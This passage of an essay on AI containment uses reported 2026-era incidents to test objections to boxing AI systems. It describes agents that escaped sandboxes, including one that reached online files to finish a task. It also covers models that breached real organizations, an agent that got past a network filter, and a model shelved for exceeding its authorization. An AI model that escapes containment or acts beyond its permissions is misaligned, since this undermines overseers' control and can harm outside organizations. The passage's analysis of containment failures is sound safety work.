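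The incident supports the objection that boxes leak. It doesn't support the objection about persuasion, because the agents escaped without persuading a gatekeeper to release them. It also didn't require superintelligence or a hidden long-term plan. The first escape attempt, in May, came from an agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task because the files it needed were online. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

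A stricter box would have closed this route. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software into each sandbox in advance instead of using a shared server, though this would have been less convenient. After the incident, it removed the server from that environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing network traffic. OpenAI also concluded in its report that prevention, detection and response must not depend on one another, much as Babcock and colleagues had advised.

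Testing a model for dangerous skills can itself be dangerous, especially with its safeguards off. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the agents' conduct as unsafe. A company that depends on capability thresholds therefore needs a reliable box for running the tests.

### Other failures and halts

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency, two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April. The testers had misconfigured the sandbox. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In an August 31 post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

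OpenAI acted faster in September. Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

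Tests can also stop a release before anything goes wrong outside the lab. On September 28, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The tests worked as a behavioral tripwire, although people made the decision and the model had to misbehave where testers could see it. Stopping a single test run in June would have been a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than giving up the launch of a major product.
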